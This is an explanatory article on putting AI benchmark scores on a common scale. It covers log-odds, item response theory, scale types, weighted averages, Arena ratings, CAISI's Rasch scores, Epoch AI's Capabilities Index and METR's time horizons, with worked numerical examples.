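# Item response theory and composite indices for putting AI benchmarks on one scale

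## Why benchmark percentages need a common scale

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored by the percentage that a system solves. Benchmarks exist for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and many other skills, but each is useful only for a short time because new systems soon solve nearly all of its tasks. Researchers who want to follow progress over many years therefore combine benchmarks into a composite index, which gives each system a single number. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from scores on 41 benchmarks. The ECI's statistical method resembles item response theory (IRT), a family of models that educational testers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together.

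### What a benchmark score records

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, arrange the raw data behind a score in a table with one row for each AI system, one column for each question, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for a right or a wrong answer. A system's score is the average of its row. Two systems can both score 60% while answering different questions correctly, and the average doesn't show this difference.

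Truong and Koyejo distinguish scoring from measuring, using a thermometer as an example. The height of the mercury is a reading, and people trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. A benchmark percentage is likewise a reading of how many tasks a system solved. It becomes a measurement of capability only with an account of how capability produces right answers. In the accounts relevant here, a statistical model assigns each system a latent capability, an unobserved number meant to explain its scores.

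### Floor, ceiling and saturation

Benchmark percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, so they can hide differences in capability between models that score near either limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each case. OpenAI's first GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later reasoning systems o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so their scores would not show which was stronger.

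A benchmark's real floor is often above 0% and its real ceiling below 100%. Random guessing scores about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, and errors in the questions or answer key can hold even a perfect system below 100%. The useful part of the benchmark is the middle, but Epoch AI points out that systems improve so fast that they spend little time there. Ho and colleagues find that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release, meaning that systems score so close to 100% that the benchmark no longer separates them.

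The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from 6.25% to 98% in little more than a year. The first figure, three of 48 problems, was the best score on the day in 2025 when Epoch AI announced the benchmark, according to a prediction-market question from that day, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Later that year Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI reported the 98% for its newest system in September 2026, in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A third-party catalogue of Epoch AI's data, LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, lists a run at 100% from the end of that month. This figure is second-hand, but it hardly matters whether it is right, because the set now has only about forty problems and the difference between 98% and 100% is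 about one problem.

The early and late scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026, and the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 Tier 4 problems corrected and 7 removed. Some early failures may therefore have been due to faulty problems, but the corrections cannot explain the rise. Even if GPT-5 Pro were credited with all 12 corrected problems on top of the six it solved, it would have solved fewer than half of the problems left after the removals. The next system, however much stronger, can now gain two points at most, so a chart of the best Tier 4 scores will go flat whatever happens to capability.

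### Log-odds and the S-shaped curve

Even before a benchmark saturates, equal steps in percentage points are a poor guide to equal steps in performance. A system that goes from 50% to 51% has cut its failures by a fiftieth. One that goes from 98% to 99% has halved them. Log-odds make this visible. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

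$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 12% | about 1 to 7 | −2.0 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 73% | about 2.7 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 88% | about 7 to 1 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Going from 98% to 99% raises the log-odds by 0.70. The first doubling on FrontierMath Tier 4, from three problems solved to six, was a gain of about six percentage points and raised the log-odds by only slightly more, 0.76.

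The logistic function, written σ, does the conversion in the other direction, from log-odds back to a chance of success:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logistic curve plots the chance of success against the log-odds as a stretched S. It is almost flat just above 0% on the far left, rises most steeply at 50%, then flattens as it approaches 100% without reaching it. The curve is symmetric about its 50% point. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 lifts the chance of success from 50% to 73%, but raising them from 4 to 5 lifts it only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

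Because of this curve, steady growth can look uneven when measured in percentages. Suppose systems' log-odds of solving a typical task rise by two a year, from −4 to 4. Their scores would be 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A reader of the percentages would see a slow start, a boom of 38 points in each of the two middle years, and then a slump, even though the log-odds rose at a constant rate.

Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because they assume that a score rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except where the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy, and that the transition between those regions is gradual. They also note that recorded scores tend to follow an S when plotted against time or training compute. This supports the general shape, but it is much weaker support for the exact logistic formula, because other S-shaped curves look almost the same in the middle and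 differ at the ends.

Log-odds do not solve the problem of saturated benchmarks. A score of 100% has infinite log-odds and a score of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so neither is usable. Scores near these limits are usable, but a single question can change their log-odds a lot. On a 50-question test, one more right answer raises the log-odds by 0.08 when the score goes from 25 to 26, but by 0.71 when it goes from 48 to 49. A lucky guess or a mistake in the answer key can then look like a large gain. Chance also affects which problems a model solves. When Epoch AI evaluated GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4, each run solved six problems, but not the same six. To compare an early system with a late one, researchers need benchmarks of different difficulty and a way to combine their scores.

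### What school testing supplies

School examiners faced this problem long before AI researchers did. If one class takes an easy exam and another takes a hard one, a pupil who scores 60% on the hard exam may well know more than a pupil who scores 75% on the easy one, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell. Item response theory places each pupil's ability and each question's (or "item's") difficulty on the same scale, and estimates them all together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

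The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version of item response theory in 1960, in a book on intelligence and attainment tests. Truong and Koyejo observe that his formula had already appeared elsewhere, but Rasch added an argument about what a measurement should be. Frederic Lord, at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, developed the theory in the same period, and his 1968 book with Melvin Novick became a standard reference. The theory came into wide use only in the late 1970s and the 1980s, when testers had the computers for it. It now underlies large examinations such as the GRE, which American graduate schools use in admissions.

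Its basic versions differ in how many numbers describe a question. In the one-parameter version, the Rasch model, a question has only a difficulty D, and a test-taker with capability C answers it correctly with probability

$$P = \sigma(C - D)$$

When a test-taker's capability C equals a question's difficulty D, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% when capability is one unit higher than difficulty and 27% when it is one unit lower. The log-odds of success are C − D, so when two people answer the same question, the difficulty cancels and the difference between their log-odds equals the difference between their capabilities. If Anna's capability is one unit above Ben's, her odds of success are about 2.7 times his on every question. Their chances might be 95% and 88% on an easy question, and 27% and 12% on a hard one. The comparison between two people therefore does not depend on the question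 used to make it, a property Rasch called specific objectivity.

The two-parameter version adds a slope α, which testers call discrimination:

$$P = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

A question with a steep slope separates people sharply around its difficulty. For someone one unit above the difficulty, a slope of 2 gives an 88% chance of a right answer, and a slope of 0.5 gives only 62%. Real questions vary in slope, so including this second parameter usually improves the fit. But the gap between Anna's log-odds and Ben's is now α times the gap in their capabilities, so it changes from question to question, and the number of right answers no longer contains all the information about a person's ability. Followers of Rasch prefer to throw out the questions that do not fit, while other testers prefer to model them. This long-standing disagreement bears on whether distances on a capability scale are equal.

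For multiple-choice tests, the three-parameter version adds a guessing rate g:

$$P = g + (1 - g)\,\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

If a model guesses blindly among four options, the guessing rate g is about 0.25, so the curve starts at 25% instead of 0%. When capability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 62.5%, halfway between the guessing rate and 100%.

The arithmetic transfers directly to AI, with AI systems in place of pupils and benchmark questions in place of exam questions. The ECI also treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question, using a percentage where the two-parameter formula has a probability. But Truong and Koyejo note that human abilities change slowly, whereas AI abilities can change suddenly with a new release, and that the "population" of AI systems is whatever set researchers happened to evaluate. Difficulties estimated from one generation of systems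 may not hold for the next.

### Three kinds of scale

Item response theory gives every system a number, and how those numbers can be used depends on the kind of scale they form. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the changes they can undergo without losing information, and three of his types matter here.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, runs from 1 for the softest minerals to 10 for the hardest, but the difference in hardness between 9 and 10 need not equal the difference between 1 and 2. Any transformation that keeps the order, such as squaring the Mohs values, gives an equally good ordinal scale.

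On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the rise from 20 to 30. Ratios are meaningless because the zero is set by convention. An object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Measurement in Science*). Multiplying all values by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting to Fahrenheit, keeps equal differences equal, but squaring the values does not.

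A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank. Only multiplying by a positive constant, as when converting metres to feet, preserves a ratio scale.

The type of scale a benchmark percentage belongs to depends on how people use it. As a count of solved tasks, it has a true zero, and 80% is twice 40%. When people use it to measure capability, they can safely use it only to rank models, and even the ranking fails near the benchmark's floor and ceiling.

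Suppose three systems, released a year apart, have index values of 1, 2 and 3, so progress looks steady. Squaring the values gives 1, 4 and 9, and progress seems to speed up. Taking square roots gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, and progress seems to slow down. All three versions rank the systems identically. If the index is only ordinal, the data give no reason to prefer one version, so whether AI progress is accelerating depends on which numbering is chosen. On an interval scale, the only permitted changes are multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, which keep equal gains equal. For example, doubling the original values and adding 100 gives 102, 104 and 106. A claim that progress has sped up, or that its pace has doubled, therefore holds on every permitted version of an interval scale. Neither claim needs a true zero, but the claim that one system is twice as capable as another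 does.

Converting percentages to log-odds is one of these order-preserving changes. It changes the spacing between scores but not their ranking, so it cannot on its own turn an ordinal scale into an interval one. Stevens thought psychological measurement usually aims for an interval scale, and wrote that it "sometimes succeeds".

Anyone who builds a capability index first has to choose a kind of common scale, and then a formula that turns scores into capability and difficulty. The next steps are to choose the benchmark scores, fix the unit, and estimate the uncertainty. Judging the result means testing whether one number per system is enough, then examining the evidence that equal distances on the scale mean equal gains. It makes sense only after these checks to fit a growth curve and look for an acceleration, compare the curve with measures from outside the index, and decide how far to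 trust a reported speed-up.

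## Choosing a kind of common scale

### Weighted averages

The simplest way to turn many benchmarks into one number is to average their percentages. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, does this in its Intelligence Index. In version 5.0, four categories of tests (Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General) each count for 25%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists the category scores of one system, Mistral Large 4, as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their mean is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0.

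The total depends on the weights as much as on the scores. If Coding and Science counted for 35% each and the other two categories for 15% each, Mistral Large 4 would get 22.0. With the weights swapped, it would get 30.1. The data can't determine which weights are right, because choosing weights means judging which skills matter.

One point on the index is one percentage point on this mix of tests. A system can gain it by improving four points in one category or one point in each. A rise from 10% to 20% on a test counts the same as a rise from 85% to 95%, although the second is larger in log-odds. The average is also limited by the floor and ceiling of each test. Once all the leading systems score 97% on a test, it adds the same amount to each of their averages, so only the other tests affect their ranking, whatever the official weights are.

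An average needs a score for every system on every test. If the company averaged only the available scores, a system could rise in the ranking by skipping its worst test.

Artificial Analysis regularly replaces tests to stay ahead of saturation, and each replacement changes the scale. On version 3.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 73, the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, according to the news site Aigazine. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 averaged ten benchmarks, three of them new, and that GPT-5.2 led with 51.

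Something similar happened in late summer 2026. On 17 August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded a score of 52 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI system, at its maximum setting. When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3, the same system at the same setting scored 38. The category weights had not changed in that version, but the company had adopted a newer edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and replaced another test that counted for 5% of the total. Replacing that test could lower the total by at most five points, so most of the 14-point drop must come from the new Terminal-Bench or from other changes made since August.

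The published totals would make AI systems appear to have got worse over the year. The only way to fix this is to run the old systems on the new tests, which becomes impossible once developers withdraw those systems. A weighted average can compare the systems available at one moment, but it is poorly suited to measuring whether progress has sped up over several years.

### Ratings from head-to-head votes

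One component of the Artificial Analysis index is an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. An Elo rating comes from the results of contests between two players and can change as new results arrive. Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in the official total, so the published rating can later differ from the frozen one. The best-known ratings of this kind for AI come from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a request, two anonymous systems answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer.

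The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such votes into ratings. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(R_A - R_B)$$

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a question. A computer searches for the ratings under which the recorded votes are most probable. By the chess convention, the ratings are then stretched so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

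$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 20 points predicts a win in 53% of contests, a lead of 100 points in 64%, and a lead of 200 points in 76%. The ratings of two systems can be compared even if the systems have never met, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. Only differences between ratings have meaning, so somebody has to anchor the scale by assigning one system a rating.

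A scale fitted to pairwise votes between models has an unusually clear unit. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other, and anyone with the votes can check the prediction. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes, a gap of a given size also means the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale.

Arena ratings depend on which answers voters like and what they choose to ask. If both systems answer a simple question correctly, the vote goes to the one with the better tone or layout. An improvement at proving theorems raises the rating only to the extent that voters ask for proofs and can recognise a correct one. Arena ratings can therefore flatten while systems keep improving at hard tasks, a form of saturation that doesn't show up as a score near 100%. Votes are also expensive to collect in large numbers, and Ho and colleagues list not needing a crowd as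 an advantage of their method.

### Item response theory on single questions

Question-level IRT uses the same arithmetic, with an answer key in place of the voters. Its input is the table of right and wrong answers used to compute the benchmark scores.

Some researchers have used it mainly to save money. Testing a single model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, could cost more than $10,000, and Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, looked for a way to get nearly the same score from far fewer questions. They used a two-parameter model with several abilities per system:

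$$P = \sigma(\alpha_i \cdot \theta_l - \beta_i)$$

Here θ_l is a list of abilities for system l, α_i is a list showing how heavily question i draws on each ability, and a higher β_i means a harder question. They fitted the model to systems that had already answered every question, then grouped questions with similar fitted values and took one question from the middle of each group. A new system answers only these questions. The basic version of the estimate combines its real answers to them with the fitted model's expected results on all the others.

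tinyBenchmarks used 100 chosen questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions, to estimate the full scores of newly released systems to within about 2% on average. This is good evidence that IRT can predict unseen answers. But tinyBenchmarks estimated a percentage score from fewer questions and did not build a capability scale. It gave each system several abilities, so it had no single number for ranking systems.

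A year later Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used IRT to examine the benchmarks themselves. They ran 12 language models on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 questions in total, and gave each question four numbers:

$$P = g + (u - g)\,\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

The guessing rate g, the slope α and the difficulty D are the same as in the three-parameter version. The new parameter, u, is the chance that a perfect system would succeed, which falls below 100% when a question is vague or its answer key is wrong. A neural network estimated all these values together.

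The main finding was that the tests were too easy for the best systems. Few questions had a difficulty above 1.0, while DeepSeek-V3, then one of the strongest models, had a capability above 3.0 on the same scale. With a slope of 1 and no guessing, a system two units above a question answers it correctly 88% of the time. Some questions also had high guessing rates, which Zhou and colleagues read as a sign that models had seen the answers in training. Science benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond contained many questions with a low u.

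They also used Kendall's τ to compare the benchmark rankings with a ranking from two vote-based leaderboards, one of them Chatbot Arena. τ is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and −1 when they reverse every pair. Using all the questions, τ was 0.64 with weak models included (8 of 45 pairs reversed) and 0.24 without them (8 of 21), so every disagreement was between two strong systems. When they kept only the 1,000 questions whose answers should reveal most about a system's capability, τ among the strong systems rose to 0.90, or one reversed pair. The improvement is large, but it rests on 21 pairs, and the questions were chosen using answers from the same systems.

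The small number of systems is a general problem. Zhou and colleagues estimated four numbers for each question from twelve right-or-wrong answers, one per model. To check that the estimates were stable, they removed questions at random and refitted, and the new estimates had correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with those from the full fit. This check doesn't test how the estimates would change with twelve different models.

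Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that psychometricians built the standard estimation tools for human testing. AI benchmarks have far more questions and fewer test-takers, whose capabilities may be skewed or clustered, while traditional methods often assume that abilities follow a bell curve.

Despite these doubts, a government evaluator now publishes scores of this kind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, released an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. CAISI (2026) fitted the Rasch model, the simplest in item response theory, to task-by-task results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It chose the Rasch model because it was easy to use and predicted well. The fixed slope also leaves fewer parameters to estimate from a small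 set of systems. CAISI weighted the five subject domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, and it kept budgets and supporting software the same across models.

The resulting scores were 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 749 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, with margins of error between 27 and 46 points. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 therefore has about three times the odds of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about a quarter of the time. A second report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), gives the unit as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points. The two statements agree, since a tenfold increase over 400 points is a factor of about 3.2 over 200. Chess ratings use the same unit. Like the Arena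 unit, it has the advantage of a stated meaning in odds, but the odds are of solving a task rather than winning a vote.

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the 285 hacking challenges in one benchmark and used the fitted model to estimate the full score, 32%, from the rest of the data, much as tinyBenchmarks does.

The choice of tests still shapes the result. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 appeared to match Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI committed to its list in advance, which guards against picking tests after seeing results, but a different reasonable list could give a different lag.

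A single number can also hide a system's uneven strengths. DeepSeek V4 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, although all the scores were near the maximum. In its July report, CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber skills alongside the overall one. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on the overall scale and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the cyber scale.

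### Item response theory on whole benchmarks

Question-level IRT needs a record of which questions each system got right, but developers usually publish only a percentage. The ECI uses these percentages, treating each benchmark as a single question.

IRT makes much more evidence usable than a weighted average does. The version that Ho and colleagues described in 2025 used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which fill less than a fifth of the 6,802 cells in a complete table. A weighted average doesn't work with so many gaps, but IRT does, because systems that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. To strengthen the links, Ho and colleagues left out every system with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

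The method gains coverage but loses detail. Because it uses only percentages, it can't identify a faulty question or one that a model had memorised. Many of the percentages also come from outside evaluators who gave different systems different supporting software. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the fit tends to overestimate the difficulty of a new benchmark that has almost no high scores yet.

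The unit has no meaning outside the index. Ho and colleagues concede that a capability of about 2.6 for GPT-5 means little to a reader, and they suggest measuring differences in jumps between familiar systems. By that measure, OpenAI's o1-mini was half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4.

A CAISI point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, but an ECI point does not, because the ECI gives each benchmark its own slope. One unit of capability multiplies the odds by 7.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 2, and by 1.6 on one with a slope of 0.5. Equal changes in the odds therefore can't justify calling two ECI gains equal, as they could for CAISI's score.

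Ho and colleagues also offer a translation into human working time, based on the correlation between their capabilities and METR's time horizons.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, builds human time into the measurement from the start. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software and machine learning for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Converting a set of data files takes about an hour, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight.

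Kwa and colleagues paid or asked skilled people to do most of the tasks and timed them. The more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without a usable attempt, researchers estimated the length. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

The formula looks like IRT, but the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of its human time t:

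$$P = \sigma(\beta(\ln h - \ln t))$$

The fit estimates two numbers for each AI system. The time horizon h is the task length at which P, the system's chance of success, is 50%. The slope β measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time is between one-sixth and one-quarter of h. If it is one-fifth of h, β is about 0.86. A system with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 64% of half-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks.

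Kwa and colleagues set task difficulties beforehand from human completion times, so they can compute each system's time horizon separately. In ordinary IRT, adding a system can change the estimated difficulties and therefore the other systems' estimated capabilities.

A time horizon is easy to grasp, but its meaning depends on whose time METR measures. In a small test on real problems from one of METR's own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI results fitted the contractors' times better, so a horizon of an hour means an hour for a capable person new to the project. Human times also include reading the instructions and working out how to submit, which together took between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes in a sample of recordings.

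METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether these two rises are equal gains. They used a version of the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of each task from the AI results in METR's later data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, where METR had assumed a straight line.

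The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that took people two minutes, so the first tenfold rise was much easier than the second. The flexible curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than the straight line did on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The time people spend on instructions may partly explain the flat stretch.

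Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the estimated capabilities without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, the estimates were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line fit. This suggests that METR's chart tracks software capability well, but that the minutes on its axis are less reliable.

Two limits are harder to fix. The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising in a straight line on longer ones. The method also fails where the time a task takes people doesn't predict AI success. They report that the correlation was low when METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks.

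| Method | Unit | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (Artificial Analysis) | One percentage point on a chosen mixture of tests | A score for every system on every test | New tests or weights change the scale |
| Head-to-head votes (Arena) | A gap that predicts a win rate; 400 points is 10-to-1 odds | Many human votes, with all systems connected through opponents | Records what voters like on the requests they bring |
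| IRT on single questions (CAISI) | Odds of solving a task; 400 points is a tenfold increase | A right-or-wrong record for every question | Few systems from which to estimate many questions |
| IRT on whole benchmarks (ECI) | A gap between familiar systems | Published percentages from overlapping benchmarks | The unit has no outside meaning, and its effect on the odds differs by benchmark |
| Time horizon (METR) | Minutes or hours of skilled human work | Timed human attempts and repeated AI attempts | Equal multiples of time are not always equal steps in difficulty |

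## How one formula turns scores into capability and difficulty

Of these units, the ECI point is the hardest to picture. An ECI value still has definite consequences, because one formula converts it into an expected score on every benchmark in the index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

$$\text{expected score}(m, b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

Here C_m is the capability of system m, which Epoch AI publishes as the system's ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as capability, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter formula of item response theory. It predicts a score by subtracting the difficulty from the capability, multiplying by the slope, and converting the resulting log-odds into a percentage with the logistic function σ. If a system's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the log-odds are zero and the predicted score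 is 50%.

Epoch AI uses only the scores to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It makes no assumptions about how capability or difficulty relates to release dates, developers or computing power, so the formula doesn't favour steady growth over any other pattern.

### Two benchmarks with the same difficulty

Epoch AI explains the slope by comparing WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. The first row of the table follows from the formula, and the other rows are Epoch AI's figures.

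| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 130 | 23% | 4% |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row depends only on the slope. Going from a score of 20% (log-odds −1.39) to 80% (log-odds 1.39) takes a gain of 2.77 in log-odds. Each ECI point adds 0.08 on WeirdML, so that gain takes about 35 points (2.77 / 0.08). On ARC-AGI each point adds 0.21, so it takes about 13 (2.77 / 0.21).

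Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. This 20-point gain should raise a score by about 36 percentage points on WeirdML and about 68 on ARC-AGI, so neither benchmark alone shows how large the gain in capability is.

The formula also works backwards, from a score p to a capability:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If luck lifts a system's score from 50% to 55%, the capability estimated from that score rises by 2.5 points on WeirdML but by only 1 on ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark. A steep benchmark therefore measures capability more precisely near its own difficulty, provided that its scores are no noisier. Further away it loses this advantage. Two systems with capabilities of about 159 and 164 would score 95% and 98% on ARC-AGI, but 75% and 81% on WeirdML, where the gap is about twice as large. An index that covers many years needs steep benchmarks at many levels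 of difficulty, or shallow ones that stay useful for longer.

Actual scores scatter around the expected ones, sometimes widely. Epoch AI published the scores on three mathematics benchmarks from an earlier edition of the index, which covered 147 systems and 39 benchmarks. Falcon-180B had an ECI of 114.0 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had an ECI of 113.6, so the formula predicts nearly the same score for both on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Falcon-180B scored 54% and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 84%.

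### Linking benchmarks through shared systems

Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of systems tested on more than one benchmark, rather than setting it by hand. A toy case with two benchmarks and three systems, where all slopes are 1, shows how this works.

| System | Score on benchmark A | Score on benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 12% |
| Z | not tested | 50% |

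Only differences between capability and difficulty enter the formula, so the zero is a free choice, and here A's difficulty is 0. The rest follows in four steps:

1. X scores 50% on A, so its capability equals A's difficulty, 0.
2. Y scores 88% on A, which is log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2.
3. Y scores 12% on B, which is log-odds of −2, so B's difficulty is two units above Y's capability, at 4.
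4. Z scores 50% on B, so its capability is 4.

X and Z have no test in common, yet the method places them four units apart. It also predicts their missing scores, 98% for Z on A and 2% for X on B. Anyone who can still run both systems can check these predictions.

The weakness is that the estimate of how much harder B is than A depends entirely on Y's scores. Suppose Y had seen some of A's questions in training and scored 95% on A instead of 88%. The log-odds of 95% are 2.94, so Y's capability rises to 2.94, and B's difficulty and Z's capability both rise to 4.94. Z gains almost one unit although its own score hasn't changed.

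Fixing the zero at B's difficulty would have kept Z in place and moved X down by the same amount. Either way, the distance between X and Z grows. This affects measurements of progress because old systems have mostly taken old benchmarks and new systems new ones. If X came out in 2023 and Z in 2026, the mistake in Y's score would look like faster progress between those years. A mistake in a link between two later benchmarks would stretch or shrink a later part of the curve, which might create an apparent speed-up or hide a real one.

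Errors also carry along a chain of benchmarks. If Z were the only link to a third, still harder benchmark, that benchmark and every system tested only on it would shift by the same 0.94, plus any error in Z's own scores. Adding shared systems can reduce these errors. If a fourth system had also taken A and B and its scores implied the original gap of 4, the two estimates would average about 4.5 and Z would move by only half a unit. Averaging reduces random errors, such as those from a lucky run, but it doesn't help if every shared system had seen A's questions, because their errors would all point the same way.

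The toy case has four scores and four unknown numbers, so some set of values fits any scores perfectly, and the fit can't be used to detect a bad one. For the 2025 version of the real index, Ho and colleagues estimated 253 numbers from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per number. They estimated one capability per system and a difficulty and a slope per benchmark, less two values that they fixed by convention.

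With so many scores, no set of values fits them all exactly. Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. Their program then adjusted all the numbers to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values, as small as it could. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version, which finds a range of plausible values for each number. This version still estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so Epoch AI warns that a new result can slightly shift the values of systems whose own scores have not changed, as happened to Z.

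### A weak link in the real data

Only five of the listed systems have scores published by Epoch AI on both GSM8K, the easiest of the three mathematics benchmarks, and OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set of competition problems. The last column shows the result of applying the toy case's arithmetic to each of these five systems, again with slopes of 1.

| System | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | Implied gap in difficulty |
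|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 3% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 82% | 4% | 4.7 |

The implied gaps range from 4.7 to 7.0, though they should all be the same. Most of the disagreement comes from the OTIS column, where the difference between 1% and 7% is two units of log-odds. All five systems scored near the ceiling of one test and the floor of the other, where small chance differences in score change the log-odds a lot. The actual fit estimates the slopes, so these gaps are not on the ECI scale, but scores near the ceiling or floor cause the same problem there.

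FrontierMath, the third benchmark, had no direct link to GSM8K because no listed system was tested on both. The index's 36 other benchmarks provided more links between easy and hard tests. Epoch AI now admits a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This makes it more likely that each system provides useful evidence about the relative difficulty of several benchmarks. Once a system is admitted, the index keeps its extreme scores too.

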